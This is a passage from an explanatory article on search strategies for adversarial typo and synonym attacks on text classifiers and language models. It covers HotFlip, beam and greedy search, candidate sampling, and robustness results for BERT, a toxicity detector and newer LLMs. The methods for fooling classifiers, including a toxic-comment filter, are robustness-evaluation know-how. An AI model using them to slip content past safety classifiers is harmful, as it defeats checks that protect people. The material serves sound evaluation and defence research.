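$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial J(x_{i-1})}{\partial c_i}$$

Each term estimates the effect of one change on the text as it stood just before that change.

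With a beam width of $b$ and a budget of $k$ changes, HotFlip takes about $b \times k$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every replacement directly in a text of $m$ characters, with an alphabet of $q$ characters, would take about $b \times k \times m \times q$ forward passes. For a 200-character news story, a 70-character alphabet, a beam width of 10 and five changes, HotFlip needs about 50 passes of each kind, while direct testing needs 700,000 forward passes. In their main experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam width of 10 and let the attacker change up to 10% of the characters. Greedy search with the same gradients was less effective, especially at making the classifier confident in a wrong label.

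However, the estimate can be poor, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a replacement moves two slots from one value to another. Lei and colleagues make this objection to gradient-based synonym attacks, since even words with similar meanings can be far apart in a classifier's internal representation. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) found that the replacement ranked first by gradient was actually the best one only 9% of the time, though the best one was in the top ten 58% of the time. They attacked search systems that retrieve documents, so the figures may differ for classifiers.

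A beam-search attack can use the gradient only to shortlist replacement words, then run the classifier on each candidate. TextAttack's version of HotFlip does this, testing the candidates with an ordinary beam search. It takes more computation than the original HotFlip but can correct a bad ranking within the shortlist.

Some classifiers also have misleading gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier whose gradients the researchers had manipulated so that HotFlip usually replaced the first word of the input first. Before the manipulation, one replacement was enough to change the prediction for 31.7% of the texts. Afterwards, it took two replacements to reach a similar share (31.4%). An evaluator who allowed only one replacement could have concluded that the classifier had become more robust, when the attack had only spent its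 first replacement on the wrong word. Poor gradient estimates therefore loosen the upper bound, but it remains valid.

For typos, the method also depends on how the classifier splits text. BERT splits words into common fragments, and a single typo can change the number of fragments, so the altered text may no longer line up with the original fragment by fragment. Jones and colleagues conclude that this makes gradient-based search for typos impossible on BERT.

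### When the first change looks harmless

Greedy search has particular trouble when two changes work only in combination. A classifier may need only one of the words "wonderful" and "loved" to recognise the review "A wonderful cast, and we loved the ending" as positive. Suppose that misspelling either word alone leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.90, misspelling both lowers it to 0.30, and misspelling "ending" lowers it to 0.88. Greedy search starts with "ending", because that is the only single typo that lowers the probability. If the budget is two typos, it then has one left and can no longer misspell both "wonderful" and "loved".

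Computer scientists call such a flat stretch in the scores a plateau. Beam search can cross it only if the beam is wide enough to keep at least one of the two typos that look useless. A width of 2 would be enough here if "ending" were the only typo with a better score. In a long text, dozens of other typos might lower the probability slightly and push both important ones out of the beam.

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, tested greedy and beam search on plateaus, but they attacked programming-by-example systems rather than text classifiers. These systems infer a short program from a few input-output pairs. Given "Ada Lovelace" → "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" → "Grace", a system may infer the rule "return the first word". The attacker changes some of the example outputs so that the system infers a wrong program. Si and Zhang define the margin between the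 intended program and a rival as the number of examples on which their outputs differ.

If the margin is 3, the intended program initially fits all the examples and the rival contradicts three. When the attacker changes one of those three outputs to match the rival, the intended program contradicts one example and the rival two. The software still infers the intended program, so the change appears to have achieved nothing. After a second such change, the intended program contradicts two examples and the rival one, and the software switches to the rival. If the margin is 2, the first change produces a tie, which the software in these tests resolved in favour of the intended program. The second change makes it switch to the rival.

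Si and Zhang ran 30 tasks at each of these margins. With one change allowed, no attack existed. With two allowed, exact search tried every combination of changes from a fixed pool and succeeded on all 30 tasks at both margins. Beam search with a width of 32 also succeeded on all of them, while greedy search succeeded on none.

The beam was wide enough to make this result almost inevitable. The pool contained only 18 single changes for the margin-2 tasks and 21 for the margin-3 tasks, so a beam of 32 could keep every first change and then try every second change on each. With two changes allowed, this is exhaustive search. The test is good evidence that greedy search can fail completely where harmful combinations exist, but weak evidence about beams too narrow to keep every first change. Plateaus this flat may also be less common in text classifiers, whose output probabilities usually shift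 at least slightly with each edit.

Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score possible within the budget when an attack has diminishing returns, meaning that a change adds less to the score the more changes the text already contains. Lei and colleagues proved that two simplified kinds of neural network have this property. The review above lacks it, because misspelling "loved" achieves nothing on its own but a great deal once "wonderful" has a typo.

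Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the score and does not ensure a wrong prediction. If the best combination would give the wrong label a score of 0.70 and an error requires more than 0.50, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only about 0.44, which is too low to cause an error.

### How a beam loses the only path

A wider beam makes such failures less likely but does not rule them out, because every round of pruning relies on the current score to predict which texts will become harmful later. The review "truly moving film" shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that beam search again has a width of 2 but now visits the words from left to right:

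1. At the first word, it keeps both "truly" and "trly".
2. At the second, it can choose from four texts, and keeps "trly movng film" (0.45) and "truly movng film" (0.40). It drops "trly moving film" (0.20).
3. At the third, it tests "trly movng flim" (0.48) and "truly movng flim" (0.42). The classifier labels both correctly, so the attack fails.

The fixed-order search missed the only harmful version, "trly moving flim", because at the second word it dropped the only text that could lead there. The search that considered every position found it with the same beam width because it could also reach it through "truly moving flim". When a search can change any position at each step, it can reach a text with two changes in two orders and a text with three changes in six, and it misses the text only if pruning blocks all of them. A fixed order allows just one path. Visiting "film" before "moving"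 would have found the error here, but an attacker can't know the right order in advance.

A search with a wider beam can miss an error that a narrower beam would have found. Suppose that a beam of width 1 keeps text A, then A's best successor, which scores 0.45, and finds an error one step later. A beam of width 2 also keeps text B. If B has two successors that score 0.49 and 0.48, they fill the beam and push out A's successor. If B's successors lead to no errors, the wider search fails.

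Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022) measured a similar effect in *Beam Search* on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They tried every beam width from 30 to 1,000. On average, 30% of these widths gave a longer solution than the width just below them. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a search with a width of eight finds every error that one with a width of four finds, even if it finds more errors overall. Running both and merging their results avoids this problem but requires extra queries.

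Lemons and colleagues also developed a version of beam search in which a single wider run keeps every text that a narrower one would have kept. The beam has numbered places, and each place can hold only successors of texts from that place or earlier ones, so adding places at the end does not affect the earlier ones. However, the beam may no longer contain the highest-scoring texts overall.

A search can also keep some texts regardless of their score. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a search for hard-to-translate passages that keeps the best 50 candidates at each step and adds 15 at random. In an attack on a classifier, this would give a low-scoring text such as "trly moving film" some chance of being kept until a later change makes it harmful.

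## Why did the typo study restrict the search further, and what did it find?

Even beam search normally tests every allowed change to the word it has reached. Jones and colleagues found that this took too much computation for typos, so their attack tried only a few typos per word. They needed the attack to compare existing systems with their own defence, which gives similar words a shared code. This leaves few enough distinct inputs to test them all. Such exhaustive testing wasn't feasible for the existing systems, so Jones and colleagues attacked them using a beam of width five, changing one word at a time.

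### Which typos the search could try

For a word with fewer than five letters, the candidate set $B'(x_i)$ consisted of four randomly chosen typos. For a word with more than five, it consisted of every typo made by deleting a single inner letter, with no insertions, substitutions or swaps.

For "miserable", this leaves seven of the 389 possible typos, from "mserable" to "miserabe". The search could not try "misreable", even though Jones and colleagues use it as an example of a typo their rules allow. For "the", the search could try four of 77 possible typos.

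The typo study also included a second attack, which could put the inner letters of a word in any order but kept the first and last letters in place. "Perturbation" could become "pretrubation" but not "repturbation". The inner letters of "perturbation" have 907,200 distinct orders, but the attack sampled only five orders at random for each word.

### Gaps in the description

The published description leaves unclear exactly which typos the search tried. The appendix has one rule for words shorter than five letters and another for words longer than five, but none for five-letter words such as "movie". Jones and colleagues then state that a word of $n$ letters has at most $\min(4, n-2)$ candidates, which contradicts their rules for almost every length. They give the limit as $n$ in the main text.

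| Letters in the word | Candidates under the rules | Limit in the appendix, $\min(4, n-2)$ | Limit in the main text, $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | no rule | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

A limit of $\max(4, n-2)$ would fit both rules, so "min" may be a mistake for "max". Jones and colleagues also call the attack "greedy" in the abstract, which is slightly puzzling because the term normally implies a beam width of 1.

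The released code only partly clears this up. Jones and colleagues' instructions for running the attack use a beam width of five and a candidate set named "LongDeleteShortAll". "LongDelete" matches the rule for long words. "ShortAll" could mean a sample from all kinds of typo, as in the paper, or every possible typo of a short word. If it means every typo, the search was more thorough than the paper suggests, and the reported bounds are probably tighter. The instructions also give no minimum length for a long word.

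The upper bound is valid under either reading, because every candidate is an allowed typo.

### How much work the restriction saved

Take a text of fifty five-letter words, each with 182 versions including the unchanged word. At the first word, the beam contains only the original text, so the search needs 182 queries. At each of the other 49 words, it tries 182 versions in each of five texts, which takes 910 queries:

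$$182 + 49 \times 910 = 44{,}772$$

With four candidates plus the unchanged word, there are five options instead of 182:

$$5 + 49 \times 25 = 1{,}230$$

The restricted search therefore needs about 36 times fewer queries. The missing rule for five-letter words makes little difference here. The total would be 984 if each five-letter word had only its three inner deletions as candidates, and 1,476 if it had five candidates, the limit in the main text.

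Beam search over the full sets would take 45 seconds for this text with a classifier that handled 1,000 texts per second, although Jones and colleagues call it "intractable". Each extra word adds 910 queries, whereas the number of queries in an exhaustive search grows exponentially and would reach about $10^{113}$ for this text.

The running time becomes a problem over whole test sets. Suppose an evaluator attacks three systems on six tasks, with 10,000 texts of this length per task. At the same speed, the full sets would take 93 days and the restricted sets two and a half days. More hardware could make the full beam search practical.

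The price is that most of the attack surface is out of reach. If each word may also stay unchanged and "movie" receives four random typos, "the movie was miserable" has

$$5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 8 = 1{,}000$$

reachable versions out of 431,842,320, or about one in 432,000. The beam then prunes these further, and the search makes at most 95 queries before it gives up.

### What happened to BERT

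Jones and colleagues tested six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. SST-2 consists of film reviews. In MRPC, the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP, whether two questions do. In MNLI and RTE, it decides whether one text follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They left out two tasks scored by correlation, because robust accuracy requires marking each example right or wrong, and a correlation can't be broken down that way. They dropped a third because most systems did no better on it than always choosing the most common label.

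They attacked three systems:

- BERT, trained separately on each task.
- BERT with data augmentation, which also trained on four randomly misspelled copies of each example.
- BERT with a typo corrector from Pruthi and colleagues, a separate network that tries to repair the words before BERT reads them.

The table gives each system's standard accuracy, followed by its accuracy under attack. The last column gives results for the letter-reordering attack, which the typo study ran on plain BERT.

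| Task | BERT, typos | Data augmentation, typos | Typo corrector, typos | BERT, reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8% → 8.7% | 92.2% → 17.1% | 89.6% → 53.2% | 93.8% → 28.1% |
| MRPC | 87.7% → 10.0% | 84.3% → 1.0% | 80.9% → 30.1% | 87.7% → 15.9% |
| QQP | 91.3% → 17.4% | 88.7% → 27.6% | 87.6% → 52.0% | 91.2% → 33.0% |
| MNLI | 84.6% → 0.7% | 83.0% → 15.4% | 75.9% → 23.0% | 84.3% → 4.9% |
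| QNLI | 88.6% → 0.7% | 87.4% → 10.7% | 80.5% → 32.3% | 88.9% → 6.2% |
| RTE | 71.1% → 1.8% | 63.5% → 1.4% | 54.9% → 21.3% | 71.1% → 5.8% |
| **Average** | **86.2% → 6.6%** | **83.1% → 12.2%** | **78.2% → 35.3%** | **86.2% → 15.7%** |

On every task, plain BERT's accuracy under attack was far below what random guessing achieves on ordinary text, because an input counts as an error if the model misclassifies even one altered version of it.

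Data augmentation raised the average from 6.6% to 12.2%, but on MRPC the augmented model did worse than plain BERT, at 1.0% against 10.0%. Four random copies expose a classifier to typical typos, while the attack searches for the most damaging combination.

The typo corrector helped much more, though it lowered average accuracy on clean text by eight points. On RTE, BERT with the corrector scored 54.9% before any attack, slightly better than guessing between two labels at random. The corrector's protection depended heavily on how many words the attacker could change. On SST-2, Pruthi and colleagues had reported 75.0% accuracy for their defence against a single typo per review. When Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, accuracy with the corrector fell to 53.2%.

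BERT was slightly more robust to letter reordering than to typos, perhaps because reordering cannot change many common words. A three-letter word has only one inner letter, so "the" and "was" never change, and a four-letter word has at most one alternative. "The movie was miserable" has 30,240 versions under the reordering rules, compared with 432 million under the typo rules.

### Why such a weak attack was enough

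A search that tries so few typos can still prove that a classifier is fragile, because trying more would not remove the errors already found. BERT's average robust accuracy over the full attack surface is therefore at most 6.6%.

The result for the typo corrector is much less precise. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 35.3%, and Jones and colleagues expected it to be far below 35.3% because the search had explored only a tiny part of the attack surface.

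The way a corrector works gives another reason to expect this. When it repairs a typo, BERT's output does not change because BERT receives the original word. Suppose the corrector repairs 90% of the 181 possible typos of a five-letter word. It would leave about 18 unrepaired, but a random sample of four would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. On longer words, the attack tried only deletions, so it would have missed the corrector's main weakness if the corrector handled deletions well and insertions badly.

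Jones and colleagues' comparison held despite this looseness. Their best encoding defence had an exact average robust accuracy of 71.3%, while the corrector's true average was at most 35.3%. Their defence was therefore ahead by at least 36 points, and a stronger attack on the corrector could not have narrowed that lead.

### Typos and newer language models

These results date from 2020 and concern BERT, which is much smaller than current language models. Recent studies have tested typos on larger models, but often by misspelling words at random instead of searching for harmful typos. Testing one random version takes a single query, while the restricted beam search can take over a thousand.

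Accuracy on random versions is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, but usually a very loose one. If 1% of a text's allowed versions cause an error, testing one random version has a 1% chance of finding an error. Testing 1,230 independent random versions would have only about a four in a million chance of finding none.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one random character per word in a set share of the words. They either replaced the character with one from a neighbouring key or swapped it with the character beside it. One of their four tests was BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage and so amounts to two-label classification. They used 1,000 examples and three random seeds for the open models, but only 100 examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

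| Model on BoolQ | No typos | Wrong key, 10% of words | Swap, 10% of words | Wrong key, 30% of words | Swap, 30% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.5% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 51.8% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.7% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 82% | 85% | not tested | not tested |
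| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 77% | 87% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 89% | 70% | 86% | not tested | not tested |

Even without a search, wrong-key typos in a tenth of the words lowered every model's score by 6 to 19 points. With 30% of the words misspelled, some of the open models did little better than guessing. The figures for the OpenAI models are rough, because with 100 examples, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. On another test, GPT-5.4 scored three points higher with swapped letters than without.

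Averaged over all four tests, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong keys and to 85.8% with swaps. With extended reasoning, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% with wrong keys and to 81.8% with swaps. These averages include a set of maths problems, where a typo can alter a number and therefore the correct answer. On problems that the open models had solved before the swap, swaps that hit a number led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. Some of those errors don't reflect a lack of robustness, so BoolQ is the better measure of it.

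Correcting the text first was as unreliable for these models as it had been for BERT. In a test of 100 BoolQ examples with Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong keys but slightly increased the loss from swaps. When the model corrected the text instead, accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

Random typos did much less harm in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on seven French tasks, including rating reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With wrong-key typos in about 10% of the words, the models lost between 0.89 and 4.02 points. Averaged over these typos and two milder changes, missing accents and missing apostrophes, the losses ranged from 0.63 to 1.79 points. The study kept typos out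 of numbers and other key words and checked that the correct answers still applied. These precautions may explain part of the difference from the English results, but the models, tasks and language also differed.

These results don't show that newer models would withstand the attack that reduced BERT to 6.6%. That attack could change almost every word as it searched, while GPT-5.4's 77% on BoolQ comes from one random version of each text with a tenth of its words changed. A fair comparison would require running the same search, with the same allowed changes, on both models.

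Typos chosen by a search have harmed at least one newer classifier more than random typos might suggest. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of human preferences between long answers to questions, used DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters in key words, on a classifier trained to predict those preferences. The classifier was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that can read much longer texts. It was right on about 65% of 1,416 unaltered test examples, and the attack changed its prediction on 25%. Accuracy under attack was about 40% if that share refers to all the examples, or about 49% if it refers only to those the classifier had first got right. The same altered texts lowered GPT-4o's performance on the task by roughly a tenth, although the search had chosen the typos to fool ModernBERT, without querying GPT-4o.

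## What does leaving candidates out cost, and how should they be chosen?

An attack cannot find an error that requires a typo outside its candidate set. How many errors it misses for this reason depends on how common harmful typos are and how it picks its candidates.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose that a word has $N$ possible typos, that $m$ of them would cause an error on their own, and that the attack draws $k$ different typos at random. It can draw $\binom{N}{k}$ samples, all equally likely. A sample misses every harmful typo if it comes entirely from the $N-m$ harmless ones, and there are $\binom{N-m}{k}$ such samples. The chance of a miss is therefore

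$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

A five-letter word such as "movie" has 181 typos. If nine of them are harmful and the attack draws four, the chance of a miss is

$$\frac{172}{181}\times\frac{171}{180}\times\frac{170}{179}\times\frac{169}{178} \approx 0.814$$

Each fraction is the chance that the next draw is also harmless. With only one such word, the attack draws no harmful candidate about 81% of the time. A harmful candidate for any one word is enough, so with twenty words the chance of drawing none falls to $0.814^{20}$, or less than 2%.

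| Harmful typos per word | One word | Five words | Twenty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 181 | 97.8% | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| 9 of 181 | 81.4% | 35.7% | 1.6% |
| 18 of 181 | 65.5% | 12.1% | 0.02% |

Multiplying the chances assumes that the attack draws typos independently for each word. A program that draws typos once for "the" and reuses them wherever "the" appears makes fewer independent draws than the text has words. The table also assumes that every word has the same number of harmful typos. If only one word has any, the chance of a miss stays at 81% however long the text is.

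The odds are far worse when an error needs a combination. Suppose that it takes one particular typo in each of two words. The attack draws each with a chance of 4/181, so it draws both with a chance of

$$\left(\frac{4}{181}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}048}$$

or about once in 2,000 tries. If the error takes a particular typo in each of three words, the chance is about one in 93,000. Combinations are easier to find when many of them work. If any of nine typos in one word causes an error together with any of nine in the other, the attack has a usable pair in 3.5% of runs.

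Random sampling finds widespread weaknesses but misses rare combinations of changes that fool the classifier. Its upper bound on robust accuracy is therefore likely to be fairly tight for a fragile classifier but loose for one whose remaining errors are rare.

### Drawing again or drawing more

An evaluator can repeat the attack with new random candidates and merge the results. If one run misses with probability $P$, then $r$ independent runs all miss with probability $P^r$. For the single word with nine harmful typos, two runs of four candidates both miss 66% of the time, and one run of eight misses equally often.

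When an error needs a combination of typos, one run with more candidates per word is more likely to find it than several runs with fewer. Two runs of four candidates find the pair about once in 1,024 tries, while one run of eight finds it once in 512 with roughly the same number of queries. Separate runs do worse because they cannot combine a typo from one run with a typo from another. In general, if an error needs a particular typo in each of $d$ words, using $r$ times as many candidates multiplies the chance of having them all by $r^d$, while doing $r$ runs multiplies it by at most $r$. With four candidates per word, it would take about 1,400 runs to have an even chance of finding the pair.

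Repeating an attack also helps only for words whose candidates it draws at random. Jones and colleagues used fixed candidates for long words, so repeating their attack would never have tried an insertion in "miserable".

### When extra candidates make a search worse

Adding candidates can never weaken exhaustive search, because the larger set contains every text in the smaller one, but adding them can weaken beam search.

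Take the positive review "charming story", with invented probabilities. The first candidate set contains "charmng" and "stry". The second also contains "chraming".

| Text | Probability of "positive" | In the smaller set? |
|---|---|---|
| charming story | 0.90 | yes |
| charmng story | 0.70 | yes |
| charming stry | 0.80 | yes |
| charmng stry | **0.40** | yes |
| chraming story | 0.60 | no |
| chraming stry | 0.55 | no |

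With the smaller set and a beam width of 1, the search keeps "charmng story" after the first round. It then tries "charmng stry", which the classifier labels negative. With the larger set, the search keeps "chraming story" instead, because 0.60 is lower than 0.70. It can then reach only "chraming stry", which the classifier still labels positive, so the attack fails. Exhaustive search would have found "charmng stry" with either set.

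This attack would succeed with a width of 2, since the beam would keep both misspellings of "charming". But if another candidate scored between them, such as "chaming" at 0.65, it would take the second place and the attack would fail again.

Lemons and colleagues call such candidates "cuckoo nodes", because they push better texts out of the beam as a cuckoo chick pushes eggs out of a nest. In their puzzle tests, 5% to 44% of beam widths did worse than the next narrower one, depending on the starting position. A width counted as worse whenever its solution was longer, but an attack fails on an example only if it finds no error, so widening the beam may harm attacks less often.

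Removing duplicates gives the beam more room but can cause the same problem. Lemons and colleagues designed the version of beam search with numbered places so that widening the beam could never make the result worse, but it lost this guarantee when they removed duplicates in the ordinary way. If the search first reached a text from a later place, the text counted as already seen, and an earlier place could no longer use it. They restored the guarantee by recording the place from which the search had reached each text and ignoring copies from later places. Even in this version, adding candidates can make the result worse, because a new candidate can displace the best successor of the text in place 1. As with two beam widths, running the search with both candidate sets and merging the results avoids the problem.

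Another option is to keep every text the search already holds and add the best new ones at each word. Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*. Against BERT on SST-2 and Yelp reviews, their version with a width of 1 succeeded more often than ordinary beam search with a width of 6.

However, width means something different in each search. With a width of 1, the modified search holds one more text after every word, so over 15 words it extends 120 texts, compared with 85 for an ordinary beam of six. The ordinary version, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, also replaces every word it reaches. Their modified version can skip words because it keeps older texts, which is a considerable advantage when an attack counts as failed if it changes more than 25% of the words. The result therefore doesn't show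 how much of the gain comes from undoing bad pruning.

### Ranking by gradient and checking by query

An attack can estimate which candidates are harmful and test those first, instead of drawing candidates at random. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) did this with HotFlip+, an extension of HotFlip, to attack a character-level classifier that detected toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions.

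HotFlip+ keeps a beam of three texts. It first uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. If an estimate is better than the worst one in the new beam, HotFlip+ runs the classifier on the altered text and adds that text to the beam only if its actual toxicity score is low enough.

The table shows how many characters each method had to replace, on average, before the classifier stopped labelling a comment toxic. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and needed many replacements, so the third column excludes them. The times are calculated from the reported slow-downs.

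| Method | Replacements, all comments | Replacements, 85% of comments | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+, width 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 s |
| HotFlip, width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 s |
| HotFlip, width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 s |
| HotFlip, width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 s |
| Random position and character | 56.0 | 24.57 | not reported |
| Position with most attention, random character | 70.6 | 36.09 | not reported |

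An attack that needs fewer replacements will break more texts within a fixed perturbation budget. Checking the estimates helped more than widening the beam. HotFlip+, which checks them, needed fewer replacements than HotFlip with a beam more than three times as wide, though it took almost three times as long. Doubling HotFlip's width from 5 to 10 doubled the time but barely changed the results. On the 85% of comments without repeated profanities, a width of 1 worked nearly as well as 10.

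The method in the last row ranked characters for replacement by the classifier's attention weights, which show how strongly the classifier draws on each part of the text. It needed more replacements than choosing characters at random.

Gil and colleagues also trained a network to imitate HotFlip+ by predicting which character to replace and with what. It needed 5.05 replacements on average but took about 0.06 seconds per attack. An evaluator could use such a network to suggest candidates quickly, then check them by querying the classifier.

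### Deciding when to stop checking

A ranking still leaves the question of how far down the list to go. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, answered it with an adjustable cutoff. They wanted to find every single-word replacement that would change a classifier's prediction, using any of about 30,000 words in any position and ignoring meaning. A 43-word news story has about 1.3 million such replacements. Their algorithm has four steps:

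1. Replace each word in turn with a mask, a neutral placeholder, and compute the classifier's prediction and gradients.
2. Use the gradient at the mask to estimate the probability of the correct label for every word that could go there.
3. Test the replacements with real queries, starting with the lowest estimated probability, and stop after $c$ failures in a row.
4. Test words that have already changed the prediction on many other texts with the same label, each in its most promising position. Stop again after $c$ failures in a row.

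A larger cutoff $c$ makes the search more thorough but slower. If 1% of the remaining replacements were harmful and came in random order, the search would end before finding a harmful one 28% of the time with a cutoff of 128, but only 0.6% of the time with a cutoff of 512. With no cutoff, the algorithm tests every remaining replacement and gives the exact result. Xu and colleagues tried values from 128 to 2,048 and found that a fairly small cutoff saved a lot of time while missing few harmful replacements.

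Their measure of robustness is the share of sentence-word pairs in which the word causes no error wherever it is put in the sentence. For BERT, the algorithm estimated this share at 91.5% on AG News and 86.4% on film reviews. Exhaustive search gave 90.9% and 83.8%, but took 720 and 415 seconds per sentence. The algorithm therefore found about 93% of the harmful pairs on AG News and 84% on the film reviews. Estimating robust accuracy is easier, because the search needs to find only one harmful replacement per sentence.

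Xu and colleagues also tested two designs that need less computation. In one, they took the gradients from the original sentence instead of masking each word, which requires a single forward and backward pass instead of one for every word. In the other, they checked each word only in its most promising position. Both were further from the exact value for the same running time.

The fourth step takes advantage of words that change the classifier's prediction on many texts. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the classifier label business stories as technology news. The most harmful 0.1% of words could change the prediction on as many as 38.7% of the news stories and 49.4% of the film reviews.

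Xu and colleagues then built an attack that tried only the 50 most harmful words and changed one word per text. It succeeded on 82.7% of the news stories and 93.5% of the film reviews, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler, which can change several words. But TextFooler must use near-synonyms, so some of the difference comes from the looser rules of Xu and colleagues' attack.

The same approach could work for typos. An evaluator could record which misspellings cause errors on a set of training texts and try those first on the test set. The bound would stay valid however the candidates were chosen, as long as the attack surface includes them.

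### Choosing positions instead of replacements

An attack can also limit where it makes changes and try every allowed change there. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this with Charmer, their character-level attack. The SST-2 reviews had an average of 214 positions to edit. With one edit allowed, the success rate rose as Charmer tried more of the top-ranked positions, but the gains were small beyond 20. For every number of positions tested, ranking them worked much better than choosing at random and added only about a quarter of a second per text.

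With more edits allowed, trying fewer positions usually lowered the attack's success rate only slightly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed up to 20 edits on AG News and 10 on the other tasks. When Charmer tried only the top position instead of the top 20, its success rate against BERT stayed at 100% on SST-2. On AG News, it fell from 98.5% to 95.9%, while the average time fell from 8.7 to 3.1 seconds. On RTE, however, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 89.6%. These were all greedy searches, so we can't tell from them whether a wider beam would have made up for having fewer positions.

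Better ranking can both save queries and tighten the bound. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) describes new ways of ranking words and replacements that cut a genetic attack's average on IMDB from 6,493 queries to 212. Accuracy under attack also fell significantly, though the attack changed slightly more words. The attack in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) used at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, but its success rate was lower by less than two percentage points.

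### Filtering by context

Synonym attacks can use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text, as *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) does with BERT. The attack succeeded more often when it tried more of BERT's suggestions, and dropping low-probability suggestions reduced the number of queries. *TABS* (Choi, Kim and Lee, 2022) combines beam search with a filter based on context and similarity of meaning. It reports good results on success rate, number of queries and similarity when attacking models that match computer code to descriptions in ordinary language.

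A word can fit its context without preserving the meaning. Fazla and colleagues took suggestions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that fills a gap in a sentence using only the surrounding words, so it can suggest an antonym of the original word. Human judges rated a sample of the attacked texts: only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts came from attacks on one hardened classifier. The attack could also delete words, which probably explains much of the nonsense. A context filter like this reduces the number of candidates, but an evaluator still has to check that the remaining ones belong to the attack surface.

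Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, varied the number of candidates per word for five greedy attacks on BERT, including one that used typos. Accuracy under attack fell as the number rose, but hardly fell further beyond 50. They chose 50 as their limit for AG News and IMDB, far more than the four random typos that Jones and colleagues gave short words. This levelling-off doesn't prove that the remaining candidates are harmless, because greedy search may miss harmful combinations that include them.

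### How much does a wider beam help?

Yoo and colleagues provide the best measurements of the effect of beam width because they varied the search while holding the allowed changes fixed. The table gives their results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with replacement words drawn from either word embeddings or HowNet. Word embeddings are numerical representations that place words with similar uses close together, while HowNet is a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

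| Search | Embeddings: success | Embeddings: queries | HowNet: success | HowNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, every position | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 95.0% | 10,766 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
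| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

With embeddings, going from greedy search to a width of 4 raised the success rate by 2.5 points but took about three and a half times as many queries. Doubling the width again added only 0.7 points, or seven reviews out of 1,000, even though the search was still missing harmful texts. Particle swarm search succeeded on 47.2% of the reviews under the same rules, so beam search with a width of 8 must have missed an error in at least 4.5% of them.

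Beam search came closer to the best result on short texts. On a set of short film reviews, again with embeddings, beam search with a width of 8 and particle swarm search both succeeded on 21.8%, but beam search took 175 queries and particle swarm search took 2,413. Across the benchmark, excluding one extreme case, particle swarm search needed 6.3 times as many queries on average and succeeded only 1.2% more often. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with a width of 8 in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

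On the Yelp reviews, ranking the words raised greedy search's success rate by almost 20 percentage points when the replacements came from HowNet, but by less than half a point when they came from WordNet.

The source of replacements affected the success rate far more than the beam width did. With a width of 8, success ranged from 42.7% with embeddings to 95.6% with HowNet. But changing the source changes which replacements the attack is allowed to make, so the higher figure isn't a tighter bound on the same robust accuracy. Yoo and colleagues criticise earlier papers for changing the search and the allowed replacements together, because it is then impossible to tell which change raised the success rate.

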